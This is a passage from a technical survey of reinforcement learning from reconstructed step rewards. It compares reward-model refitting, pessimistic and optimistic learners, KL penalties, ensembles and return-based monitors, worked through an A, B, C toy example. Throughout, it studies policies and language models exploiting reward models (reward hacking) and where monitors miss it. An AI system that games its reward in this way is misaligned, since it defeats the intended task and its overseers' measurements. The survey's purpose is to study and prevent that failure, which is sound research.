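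The frozen-versus-updated comparison is good evidence that a fixed reward model goes out of date, but weaker evidence about reward exploitation. The accuracy test uses total rewards, so the updated model could distinguish right from wrong answers and still reward the wrong tokens. The outcome scores were also part of the training signal in every run, which limits how much a policy can gain from mistaken token rewards. Each reward model scored responses from its own policy, so the accuracy curves don't compare the models on the same responses.

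By default, PRIME trains the policy on rewards computed just before the reward model's latest update. Recomputing the rewards after that update made the reward model more accurate but hardly changed the outcomes the policy achieved. However, a delay of one update is very short compared with the time an episode can spend in RRD's buffer.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) fits its step rewards to comparisons between pairs of whole episodes and uses the latest snapshot of the policy as the reference model. A step then earns a positive reward only if the reward model assigns it a higher probability than that snapshot does. Cui and colleagues tried updating the reference model in a similar way in PRIME and found little difference in training reward.

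*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits such a model's total for a complete response to the final label, but the model is then used to score unfinished responses. Refitting on new outcomes doesn't remove this mismatch, since the new labels also apply only to complete responses. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that implicit token rewards can fit their training distribution as well as explicit process reward models do, but often generalise poorly. If this is right, continual updating matters more for PRIME than for a model that outputs step scores directly.

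### Four rounds of refitting on preferences

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on repeated refitting. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model trains on a reward model fitted to people's preferences between responses. This evidence is indirect, because the reward model scores a whole response and doesn't have to divide a return among steps. The experiment can show how refitting copes with a changing policy, but not whether it resolves ambiguity about how much each step contributed to the return.

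Wolf and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people so that they could measure the true reward throughout. The reward models used for training had 70 million parameters in the main experiments, and the policy had 410 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy produced pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better response in each pair. The researchers fitted a new reward model to these choices, then trained the policy on it for 6,000 steps. They ran most settings eight times.

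In the first round, the gold score eventually collapsed, turning negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. This divergence, which Wolf and colleagues used to measure distance, is the average log-ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old ones over the new policy's responses. In the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even beyond that divergence. The gap between predicted and gold reward also narrowed each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some reward exploitation remained after the fourth. Choudhury's household agent also improved over three rounds of refitting, with the smallest gain in the last.

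In every round, the distributions of predicted and gold rewards diverged again once the policy had changed enough, even when their averages were close. Refitting made the reward model more reliable over a wider range, but the policy could still leave that range within a single round.

Wolf and colleagues also tested which data to use for each refit. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, however, this gave the reward model four times as much data as using only the latest comparisons. A third method, which mixed old and new comparisons but kept the total constant, did only slightly better than using only the latest ones. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from having more data rather than from mixing old and new comparisons.

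This result is compatible with PRIME's, although the two seem to disagree about old data. Wolf and colleagues kept responses from earlier versions of the same policy, while PRIME's additional examples came from other language models. That difference may explain the contrast, but the tasks and reward models differ too much to be sure.

The starting point of each round also mattered, and restarting the policy from the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round exploited the reward again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. With the same method of selecting data, restarted policies improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, which means the policy's choices became less varied. If a policy no longer tries the behaviour it should learn, a better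 reward model does little to help.

Return decomposition usually continues training from the latest policy, so it could face the same difficulty. In the A, B, C example, the final refit recovers the true rewards, but a policy that had completely stopped taking A could not discover by trial and error that A steps earn more. Soft actor-critic offers some protection because it rewards the policy for varying its actions. Restarting the policy after each refit would be safer still, but the new policy would need many episodes to relearn the old one's useful skills.

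## Does caution about poorly covered steps help?

Refitting corrects an inflated reward only after the policy has moved towards it. A cautious learner tries to avoid that move by giving less credit to predictions that the data hardly support. It can do this in three ways:

- subtract a penalty from each estimated reward, with larger penalties for less certain estimates
- judge every policy by the worst step rewards that still fit the observed returns
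- penalise the policy for moving away from the policy that produced the data

The first two are forms of *pessimism*. The third ignores how uncertain the rewards are and uses distance from familiar behaviour as a substitute.

Most of the theory concerns *offline* learning, where the learner has a fixed set of episodes and cannot collect more. Let n be the number of episodes and H the number of steps in each (written T in the formulas above). Let C be the step-level coverage ratio of the best policy.

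### A penalty on each uncertain step

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward*, combine return decomposition with the first kind of caution. Their algorithm, PARTED, has three stages:

1. Fit step rewards to the returns by least squares. Each position in the episode has its own neural network, and the loss discourages the weights from moving far from their initial values.
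2. Calculate how uncertain each step's reward is, and multiply this by a constant β to get a penalty.
3. Work backwards from the last step (*value iteration*). The value of an action is its estimated reward plus the estimated value of what follows, minus the reward penalty and a second penalty for uncertainty about what follows. The policy takes the action with the highest value.

The difficulty is in stage 2, because the data describe whole episodes while the penalty applies to single steps. PARTED describes each step x by a list of features φ(x), and each episode by a long vector Φ(τ) that joins the features of its H steps. The matrix

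M = λI + Σ Φ(τ)Φ(τ)ᵀ, summed over the n episodes,

records which combinations of features the episodes contained. For a single step x at position h, PARTED builds a vector Φₕ(x) of the same length, with the features of x in block h and zeros everywhere else. The uncertainty of its reward is then

bₕ(x) = √(Φₕ(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ Φₕ(x)).

This measures how well the data determine the return of an imaginary episode that contains only this step.

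In the A, B, C example, every episode has four steps of each type. With one reward per type and λ = 1, the uncertainty of each type stays at about 0.82 however many episodes the learner collects. If the data policy had picked each type independently with probability ⅓, 1,000 episodes would have reduced the uncertainty to about 0.013. A step of type D, which never occurs, has an uncertainty of 1 in both cases. The penalty therefore detects both ambiguous credit and unfamiliar steps, while counting how often each step occurred would detect only unfamiliar steps.

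However, detecting the ambiguity doesn't stop the policy from exploiting it. In the original data, the penalties for A, B and C are equal, so subtracting them leaves the ranking unchanged. A learner with the estimates (0.3, 1.5, 1.2) would still take B at every step and lose all of its return. PARTED's own networks start at zero, so it would estimate (1, 1, 1), which gives no basis for preferring any policy. The penalty also lowers the value of the original mix, even though its return is known from the data to be 12. This happens because the penalty adds up the uncertainty of each step, while the errors cancel in this mix.

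The proof bounds PARTED's loss by about twice the total penalty on the best policy's steps, plus an approximation error. To show that this total shrinks as data accumulate, Xu and colleagues assume that:

- all episodes come independently from one policy
- the networks can represent the true rewards and the expected future values
- the data are well explored, meaning that the average of Φ(τ)Φ(τ)ᵀ has no eigenvalue below a fixed constant

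The loss is then on the order of D·H²/√n, where D is the networks' effective dimension. In tasks where rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, it is on the order of dH³/√n, compared with dH²/√n when every step reward is visible.

The third assumption rules out credit ambiguity, even when it is harmless. Suppose a table holds a separate reward for every state and action at each position. Adding 1 to every reward at the first step and subtracting 1 from every reward at the second never changes a return, so one eigenvalue is always zero and no data set can satisfy the assumption. Very wide networks have a similar problem, because the sum of the eigenvalues stays bounded while their number grows. But the theorem needs wide networks to keep the approximation error small. Part of that error shrinks only with the twelfth root of the width, so halving that part requires a network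 4,096 times as wide.

### The worst rewards that fit the returns

OPAC, the cautious algorithm of Ren and Xie, applies the second kind of caution. It chooses a step reward r and a value function f together, so that they make the current policy look bad without contradicting the data. Each round has two updates:

1. Choose r and f to minimise the sum of three terms. The first is how much higher f rates the current policy's actions than the actions in the data. The second is β times the inconsistency between f and r, since the value of an action should equal its reward plus the expected value of the next state. The third is β times the average squared return residual.
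2. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(f/η), where η controls the size of the change, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Without the second and third terms, the learner could give any new behaviour an arbitrarily low value. After the last round, OPAC keeps the policies from all rounds and picks one at random for each episode.

The A, B, C example shows the effect of judging policies by the worst case. Suppose the learner knows that rewards are never negative. Any such a, b and c that add up to 3 fit the returns, and the worst assignment for a policy gives all three points to the type it takes least often:

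| Steps of type A, B, C | Worst return that fits the data | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 (the data) | 12 | 12 |
| 3, 5, 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 0, 12, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 0 | 36 |

A learner that maximises the worst case keeps the original mix and its return of 12. It avoids the collapse because it applies one set of rewards to the whole episode, so errors that cancel in the data still cancel in its evaluation. But it also misses the best policy, whose return is three times as high.

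For step rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier loss bound for OPAC is of order H²√(C/n). It requires at least n rounds, candidate rewards that include the true one, and sufficiently rich value functions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with C = 2 the bound falls to a tenth of the maximum return after about 200H² episodes, which is 80,000 episodes for a 20-step task and 200 million for a 1,000-step task.

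Ren and Xie prove the matching lower bound of H²/√n only for tasks where C is at most 2, so their result doesn't show that the loss must grow with √C.

A rough calculation suggests where the H² comes from. Suppose each step has one state and two actions, and the data policy picks between them at random. The learner chooses an action at each step by comparing the average scores of the episodes with each action. If scores have a standard deviation of σ, this comparison is off by about σ/√n, so the learner misses differences smaller than that. Such mistakes at all H steps lower the learned policy's average score by about Hσ/√n in total.

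When scores range from 0 to H, σ can be of order H, for example if a grader gives either 0 or H with the right average. The loss is then about H²/√n. If the noise in the score were only the sum of H independent errors, σ would be of order √H and the loss about H^1.5/√n. Ordinary tasks may therefore be easier than the worst case.

### When only complete success pays

Caution can't make up for a score that contains almost no information. An objective that gives a reward only if every step succeeds can require about 2^H episodes even with good coverage. For example, suppose a combination lock has H switches, only one of the 2^H settings opens it, and the data come from someone who sets each switch at random. Each switch is in its correct position in about half of the episodes, so the coverage ratio is 2. But an episode opens the lock with probability only 2^−H, and a score of 0 doesn't show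 which switches were wrong.

If the learner could see whether each switch was right, one episode would reveal the whole combination. When it sees only the final score, two combinations that differ in one switch give different scores in only 2 out of 2^H episodes. Ren and Xie measure this loss of information with a coefficient κ, the squared difference between two sets of step rewards divided by the squared difference between the scores they produce. For these two combinations, κ is 2^(H−1), or about 520,000 with 20 switches.

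They also prove that a generalised version of OPAC needs only polynomially many episodes if κ and a similar coefficient for future values are moderate. However, κ also counts harmless ambiguity, so for a score that is a sum, κ is infinite unless the candidate rewards exclude such ambiguity.

The lock is a worst case because its data policy chooses actions with no information about which are correct. If a language model instead gets each of 20 steps right with an independent probability of 90%, about 12% of its attempts are fully correct, and those successes are much more informative than a long series of failures.

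### Keeping the policy near its data

The third kind of caution is the simplest to add to an existing training loop. In each round, Choudhury trains the household agent to maximise

E[Q(s,a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_prev),

where Q is the score from the process reward model, π_prev is the policy from the previous round, and KL is the divergence between the two policies. If the policy can choose any probabilities, the solution is

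π(a|s) ∝ π_prev(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β).

The new policy therefore never takes an action that the previous one never took. Among the other actions, it favours those with high scores, whether or not the scores are right. Suppose a policy in the A, B, C task starts by choosing each type with probability ⅓, and the estimates are again (0.3, 1.5, 1.2):

| β | Chance of A, B, C at each step | Predicted return | True return |
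|---|---|---|---|
| No change allowed | 33%, 33%, 33% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 31%, 35%, 34% | 12.3 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 15%, 49%, 36% | 14.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 0%, 95%, 5% | 17.8 | 0.0 |

The penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. It is the same for a move towards A, which would help, as for an equal move towards B.

A small divergence doesn't guarantee good coverage either, because it is an average over decisions. Suppose the previous policy took a reckless action once in a million decisions and the new one takes it in 1% of them. The divergence is about 0.08, while the coverage ratio is 10,000. If the reward model overrates this action by 100 points, the change raises the expected score by about 1 point, and the divergence penalty outweighs that gain only if its weight β is above about 12.

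The penalty also needs the right reference policy. Choudhury uses the previous round's policy, whose runs supplied the reward model's labels, instead of the original policy. The reward model can become less accurate as the policy being trained moves away from the one that supplied the labels.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the original policy opened drawers half of the time, but the previous round's policy does so only 1% of the time. The newest reward model was therefore fitted on few examples of drawer opening. A penalty centred on the original policy would pull the agent back towards opening drawers and discourage actions that the new data cover well. If the reward model is fitted to a buffer of old episodes, the penalty should likewise be centred on a mixture of the policies that filled the buffer.

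When the reference policy is updated each round, the penalty for departing from it limits how much the policy changes in that round, but not how much it changes in total. The household agent improved over three rounds with this penalty, but its success rate also fell under the same penalty while the process reward kept rising. At the strength Choudhury used, the penalty didn't prevent reward exploitation within a round.

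### A pessimistic reward model for summaries

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that pessimism in the reward can replace the divergence penalty. This is indirect evidence about step rewards, because the labels are preferences between whole responses and no return had to be split into steps. The policies and reward models all started from Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, and the main task was to summarise posts.

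Their method, PET, starts with a reward model fitted to preferences in the usual way and then fine-tunes it:

1. Sample 64 responses to a prompt and pick the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower this response's score relative to a response from a reference policy, while still predicting the preferences in the data well.
3. Repeat with new prompts.

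The fine-tuning looks for responses whose high scores the data don't require, and lowers those scores. Xu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO on the ordinary and the pessimistic reward models, with and without a divergence penalty. Another language model judged how often each policy's summary was better than one written by a person:

| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | Divergence | Win rate without penalty | Divergence |
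|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the divergence penalty, training with the ordinary reward model made the policy's win rate collapse to well below the 25.6% it had before reinforcement learning. Training with the pessimistic reward model raised the win rate to 40.8% without the penalty, even though the policy moved very far from the reference. Adding the penalty lowered this to 36.0%, which suggests that using both kinds of caution can be too much.

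Xu and colleagues argue that divergence penalties exclude good policies. The experiment shows that good policies exist far from the reference, but it doesn't show that they are better than policies near it. Training on the ordinary reward with a penalty reached 40.2%, nearly the same as the best result.

The gains were clearer on a second task, in which the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The model that supplied the preference labels also scored the results, so the true reward was known. PET reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for the ordinary reward with a divergence penalty.

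The theory behind PET applies only to policies that pick the best of several samples. It guarantees that picking with the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as picking with any other candidate reward, provided the data cover the resulting policy. The good experimental results for policies trained with PPO therefore don't follow from the theorem.

### The conflict between caution and exploration

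All three kinds of caution can rule out a better policy because the data don't cover it. This may be the right choice with a fixed data set, since the learner can't find out whether the policy is better. A learner that can run new episodes can instead seek out policies it is uncertain about and learn from their returns.

Efroni and colleagues do this with the same least-squares rewards and the same kind of uncertainty measure as PARTED, but they add the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. Before each episode, their first algorithm chooses the policy that maximises

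d · r̂ + ℓ · √(dᵀ M⁻¹ d),

where d contains the policy's expected step counts, M now uses the counts from past episodes, and ℓ sets the size of the bonus. In the A, B, C data with λ = 1, the square root is nearly 0 for the original mix but about 9.8 for a policy that takes only one type. The learner therefore tries one of these extreme policies. If it updates after every episode and the returns contain no noise, it wastes at most about two episodes on B and C before it finds A.

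Unlike PARTED's penalty, this bonus applies to the policy's counts as a whole, so it accounts for errors that cancel out. However, planning by maximising a sum that includes the bonus is computationally intractable in general. Subtracting the bonus instead of adding it would make the optimisation much easier if the learner knew how actions change the state.

Efroni and colleagues therefore propose *Thompson sampling*, which adds random noise to the estimated rewards and then finds the best policy for the altered rewards. The noise is larger in directions that the returns leave undetermined. With m state-action pairs and known transitions, the total return lost over n episodes grows at most as m^1.5·H√n, compared with mH√n for the intractable version. The average loss per episode therefore tends to zero in both cases. Another version also learns the transitions and has a somewhat larger bound.

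Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend optimism to large state spaces. Their algorithm is close to a mirror image of OPAC. It chooses the reward and the value function together, but it looks for the highest starting value that still fits the data. An example from their paper shows why it has to choose them together. An episode has two steps, and only the action at the second step matters:

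| | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Rival rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both sets of rewards predict a return of 0.39 for action 2. If the learner fits the rewards first and happens to choose the rival set, it takes action 2, receives the return it predicted and does not revise the rewards. It never collects the episode that would expose the error, even if it is optimistic about everything except the rewards.

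An optimistic learner that considers both sets tries action 1 because it could return 0.40, and finds that the rival set was wrong. A pessimistic learner keeps to action 2 because action 1 could return as little as 0.38. The pessimistic learner loses only 0.01 per episode here, but it would behave the same way with larger numbers.

Chen and colleagues prove that about C_cov·d·H³/ε² episodes are enough to get within ε of the best policy when returns are scaled between 0 and 1. Here d measures the complexity of the candidate rewards and value functions. C_cov is the lowest coverage ratio that an ideal data set could achieve for all candidate policies at once, so it depends on the task and not on the data already collected. In each round, the algorithm runs the new policy for the first step only, then for the first two steps, and so on, and finishes each episode with a fixed reference policy.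 This probably helps separate the contributions of early and late steps.

Optimism can still require a very large number of episodes. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks with known transitions and a d-dimensional reward in which learning from final scores takes a number of episodes exponential in d. With visible step rewards, about d²/ε² episodes would be enough.

An optimistic learner overestimates returns by design, so a gap between its predicted and true return isn't necessarily a sign of failure. The gap should shrink as the learner uses new returns to correct its estimated rewards. If trying out policies is safe, the learner can collect data optimistically, then use pessimistic estimates to choose which policy to deploy. But even one uncertain episode may be unacceptable for a car on a public road.

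### Which guarantees have faced a deep network?

The papers on PARTED, OPAC and the two optimistic methods report no experiments in their main text. Efroni and colleagues' guarantees cover only tabular problems, which have finitely many states and actions. PARTED's analysis covers neural networks, but only two-layer ones so wide that they behave almost like linear models. OPAC and Chen and colleagues' main algorithm allow general models, but each update includes an optimisation problem that could be solved only approximately with a deep network.

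Of these pessimistic methods, only PET has been tested with deep networks, and that test used whole responses, preference labels and small models. Divergence penalties are common in deep-network training, but Choudhury's experiment tests only whether one works in practice and does not check a proven bound on the loss. Xu, Wang and colleagues suggest making PARTED practical for long episodes by combining it with RRD's random subsets. An experiment with that combination would test pessimism directly on step rewards reconstructed from returns.

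## Can ensembles or fresh returns reveal the errors in time?

A cautious learning algorithm needs to estimate which reward predictions are unreliable. PARTED calculates this from a matrix that would be far too large for an ordinary deep network. The usual substitute is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained on the same task from different starting weights or on different parts of the data. If their predictions for a step differ, at least some of them must be wrong. But their predictions can also match and all be wrong, which only a true return can reveal.

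### Turning disagreement into a penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the members' scores:

- the mean, which is not cautious, because one member's large overestimate can still raise it
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) sets the reward to 0 whenever the standard deviation exceeds a threshold. This discourages unfamiliar steps only if ordinary rewards are positive. If most steps have a negative reward, a reward of 0 would encourage the policy to take unfamiliar ones.

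In all three papers, each ensemble member gives one score to a complete output. With reconstructed rewards, the learner can apply the penalty either to each step or to the predicted total, and the results can be very different.

In the A, B, C example, where only A steps earn anything, suppose three members estimate the rewards for the three types as (0.3, 1.5, 1.2), (1.5, 0.3, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.2, 0.6). Each set adds up to 3, so all three members predict every stored return perfectly. The lowest estimates for the three types are (0.3, 0.3, 0.6), so a policy trained on them takes C at every step and earns nothing. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean estimate also ranks C highest for any positive λ, because the mean is 1 for every type and the members vary least on C.

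| Steps of type A, B, C | Members' predicted returns | Sum of lowest step rewards | Lowest predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 (the data) | 12, 12, 12 | 4.8 | 12 | 12 |
| 0, 0, 12 | 14.4, 14.4, 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 0, 12, 0 | 18, 3.6, 14.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 3.6, 18, 14.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 36 |

A learner that maximises the lowest of the three whole-episode predictions stays with the original mix. The three predictions average 12 for every policy, so the lowest can reach 12 only when all three are equal, which happens only for that mix. The learner keeps its return of 12 but misses the best policy.

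Step-level penalties also penalize harmless differences between ensemble members. If every episode starts with step X and ends with step Y, one member may give 2 points to X and none to Y, while another does the reverse. Their totals agree, but taking the minimum at each step gives a total of 0 instead of 2. Eisenstein and colleagues had a similar problem with preferences between responses. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so each member can have a different constant, which makes the minimum and the median meaningless. They solved this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

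An ordinary training algorithm cannot optimise the lowest predicted return directly, because it is not a sum of fixed step rewards. But the learner can find the ensemble member that predicts the lowest return for the current policy, use that member's step rewards for the next update, and repeat. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead measures disagreement between several estimates of the action value. If each estimate learned from a different reward model, errors that cancel later in the episode would cancel in these estimates too. At the last step, however, no later errors remain to cancel the current one, so taking the minimum would again favour C.

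### When the members agree for the wrong reason

If all members start from zero, they all end at (1, 1, 1) and give the same estimate for every policy, so the ensemble doesn't reveal the error. Any differences between members come from their starting values. If those have a standard deviation of 1, the final estimates for each type have a standard deviation of about 0.82, the same as PARTED's uncertainty. If they have a standard deviation of 0.1, the members end within about 0.1 of (1, 1, 1), while the true reward for A is 3.

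Training ensemble members on different data doesn't necessarily help. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) resamples the data for each of its three reward models, but in the A, B, C example, every resampled data set would give the same equation, a + b + c = 3. The variance penalty in randomized return decomposition (RRD) leads every member to the same solution, (1, 1, 1), so it can stop an ensemble from detecting that other ways of assigning credit also fit the data.

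### What reward ensembles have achieved

The main experiments on reward ensembles use preferences between whole responses, so their evidence about step rewards is indirect.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds. A "gold" reward model took the place of people, as in the later experiment by Wolf and colleagues. In the noisier setting, they reversed a quarter of the gold model's labels. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the gold score didn't fall with either cautious method, but it did fall when they averaged the five models' scores and the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a divergence penalty with a weight of 0.01 to these methods prevented exploitation with almost no loss in gold score. A single reward model needed a weight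 of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

In the same study, with noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew during training to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. Rising variance can therefore be a warning sign. But when the reward penalizes variance, low variance is weaker evidence of safety, because the policy may have moved to responses that all members overrate.

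Eisenstein and colleagues found many such shared errors. They trained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each into five reward models, then repeated this for three model sizes and three tasks. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But on two of the tasks, reward models from different pretrained models picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

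Building ensembles from different pretrained models helped. On a summarisation task, another reward model preferred the response chosen by such an ensemble to the starting policy's response 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles built from the same pretrained model and an average of 85.3% for single reward models. But policies trained on the more diverse ensembles still exploited the reward. In one task, about half of the answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. In another, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all members of an ensemble can extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

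Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement misses these errors. Write each member's error as c + uⱼ, where c is an error that all J members share and uⱼ is independent for each member. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

The second formula doesn't contain c. With five members and Var(u) = 1, raising Var(c) from 0 to 1 leaves the expected disagreement at 0.8 but increases the variance of the average error from 0.2 to 1.2. Adding members can never reduce that variance below Var(c). Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, because raising the true quality and lowering every member's error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged.

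The predicted reward rose for every member of Choudhury's ensemble while the household agent got worse, possibly because the members shared errors. Averaging did help in the two-room grid of McKinney and colleagues, where the networks' spurious peaks were in different places.

Later work has reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three output layers and reached a gold score similar to that of three full reward models. But members that share most of their weights are likely to share more errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members that each had a small set of added weights (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in their output layer.

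### A Gaussian process for step rewards

A single probabilistic model can also estimate uncertainty. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) applies this idea to process reward models, and *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) applies it to return decomposition. A *Gaussian process* treats the reward function as random, with a mean reward μ(s,a) for each step and a *kernel* that makes the rewards of similar steps strongly correlated. Xiao and Yu compute the mean with a neural network.

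To fit the model, they give every step i a *leave-one-out* target, which is the return minus the predicted rewards of all other steps:

r̃ᵢ = R(τ) − Σₜ≠ᵢ μ(sₜ,aₜ).

They then minimise

½ (r̃ − μ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (r̃ − μ) + ½ log det K,

where K combines the kernel values for all pairs of steps in the episode with a noise term.

The targets for the individual steps contain no more information than the return. Subtracting μ(sᵢ,aᵢ) from r̃ᵢ gives the return residual, which is the same for every step, so the first term is half the squared residual times the sum of all entries in K⁻¹. The second term doesn't depend on μ. For any given kernel, (0.3, 1.5, 1.2) therefore fits the A, B, C data exactly as well as the true rewards do.

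The kernel affects how the model divides a residual among the steps. Steps that resemble many others in the episode get a smaller share. Suppose the estimates start at zero, the noise is small, and the kernel treats B and C as nearly identical but unrelated to A. The model then ends near (1.5, 0.75, 0.75). The kernel helps here because A, the unusual step, is the one that earns reward. If B were the unusual step, it would get the 1.5.

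The log-determinant term lowers the model's variance, while large residuals raise it. Xiao and Yu's algorithm gives soft actor-critic only the mean μ(s,a), so the policy never uses this variance, although they say it prevents overconfident rewards in poorly explored regions. Nothing lowers the reward for a step of type D that no episode contains.

A Gaussian process conditioned directly on the observed returns could provide a useful penalty. In the A, B, C data, with independent priors of standard deviation 1 and no noise, the uncertainty of each policy's return would essentially match the uncertainty in Efroni and colleagues' exploration bonus. A cautious learner could subtract this uncertainty from its predictions.

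Xiao and Yu tested their method on four simulated robots, with five runs each. It learned faster and reached higher returns than RRD and IRCR, most clearly on HalfCheetah. They chose these four tasks because they consider some of the others unsuitable for modelling correlations between steps. The smoothest kernel did best on three robots but worst on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. The experiments don't include a version without correlations, so we can't tell how much the kernel contributed. We also can't tell whether the policies exploited the reward, because the curves show only true returns. An earlier paper, *Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-Existent*, also inferred immediate rewards with a Gaussian process. In seven of nine games, the resulting policy did at least as well as one trained on the true immediate rewards.

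### What fresh returns reveal

A fresh return can reveal an error that all members of an ensemble share. If every member estimates the step rewards for A, B and C as (1, 1, 1), they all predict a return of 12 for an episode with 3 A, 5 B and 4 C steps. The members agree, but the actual return is 9.

If the learner calculates the average residual on new episodes before refitting r̂ on them, the negative of that average is an unbiased estimate of the model's overestimate. This requires no extra labels if every episode gets a score anyway. Random noise in the scores makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

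However, this warning is late and imprecise. In the example, the residual of −3 shows that the model is wrong about the difference between A and B, but not whether it undervalues A or overvalues B.

The correlation between predicted and true returns across episodes can give an earlier warning. Suppose the estimates are (0.3, 1.5, 1.2) and the current policy picks each type with probability ⅓. The average predicted return and the average true return are both 12, so the average residual is zero. But episodes with more B steps have higher predicted returns and lower true returns, and the correlation between the two is about −0.97. So the learner can detect that the estimated reward favors the wrong steps before the policy shifts toward them.

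Let G be an episode's predicted return and R its true return. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each episode by exp(ηG), for a small positive η, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The expected true return initially changes with η at the rate Cov(G, R), so the update lowers it if the covariance is negative. Real updates change the probabilities of actions instead of whole episodes, so the covariance is only a guide to their effect.

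Luck in where episodes start can also hide the problem. Episodes that start in easier situations may have high predicted and true returns even though the model ranks the policy's choices badly, so it is better to compare episodes that start from the same state or problem. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit of 5,000 prompts in which the overall correlation between scores and labels made a judge look much better at choosing between responses to the same prompt than it was.

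### A practical monitor and its blind spots

A learner that receives a score for every episode could use the following procedure:

1. Calculate the predicted total of each fresh episode before refitting, and record it with the true return.
2. Compare the average overestimate with that for episodes from an earlier policy that the model has never trained on, using the same r̂ for both. A growing overestimate suggests reward exploitation.
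3. Check the correlation between predicted and true returns, within groups that share a starting point if possible.
4. If the overestimate grows while the true return still rises, refit and use smaller policy updates. If the true return falls, go back to the best earlier policy and refit before continuing.

Batch size determines how soon the monitor can detect a problem. The household agent's fall from 82% to 70% would equal three standard errors with about 220 episodes before the fall and 220 after. A threshold of two standard errors would need only about 100 episodes on each side, but it would cause frequent false alarms if the learner checked after every update.

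Checks also have to be frequent. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, accuracy crashed within four updates of the first repetitive responses. Those responses had correct final answers, so their outcome scores did not reveal the problem. A monitor based on returns cannot detect behaviour that the returns wrongly reward.

If a process reward model predicts values, the monitor can instead compare its predicted chance of success with how often the policy succeeds from similar points. Outdated labels can also cause a mismatch, so the comparison should use up-to-date ones where possible.

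The monitor can also miss rare failures. If the policy behaves recklessly in 1% of episodes, a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Nor can the monitor detect that the model undervalues actions the policy never tries. In offline learning, there are no fresh episodes to check.

If scoring every episode takes too much time or money, the learner can score a random sample. Suppose, for illustration, that the residuals have a standard deviation of 5 and the model overestimates the return by 2. The average overestimate would then reach three standard errors after about 56 scored episodes. A chemist who can test ten molecules a week would need almost six weeks, and the policy would have to stay nearly unchanged during that time for the results to describe it.

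Choosing which episodes to score might reduce the amount of scoring needed. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses uncertainty to choose training data for process reward models. But Afrin and Shihab report that an earlier study of language reward models found choosing examples by ensemble disagreement no better than choosing at random. Choosing by disagreement would also tend to pass over episodes where all members make the same error. Some of the scored episodes should therefore always come from a random sample, and only those should count towards the simple average residual.

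## Can the step rewards be tied to the true return so that errors do not pay?

A learner that receives the true return after every episode can add the return residual (the true return minus the sum of the predicted step rewards) to the reward, so that the episode's total reward always equals its true return. Overestimating a step then does not raise the total, but it can still mislead a learner that gives too little weight to later rewards.

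### Return equivalence

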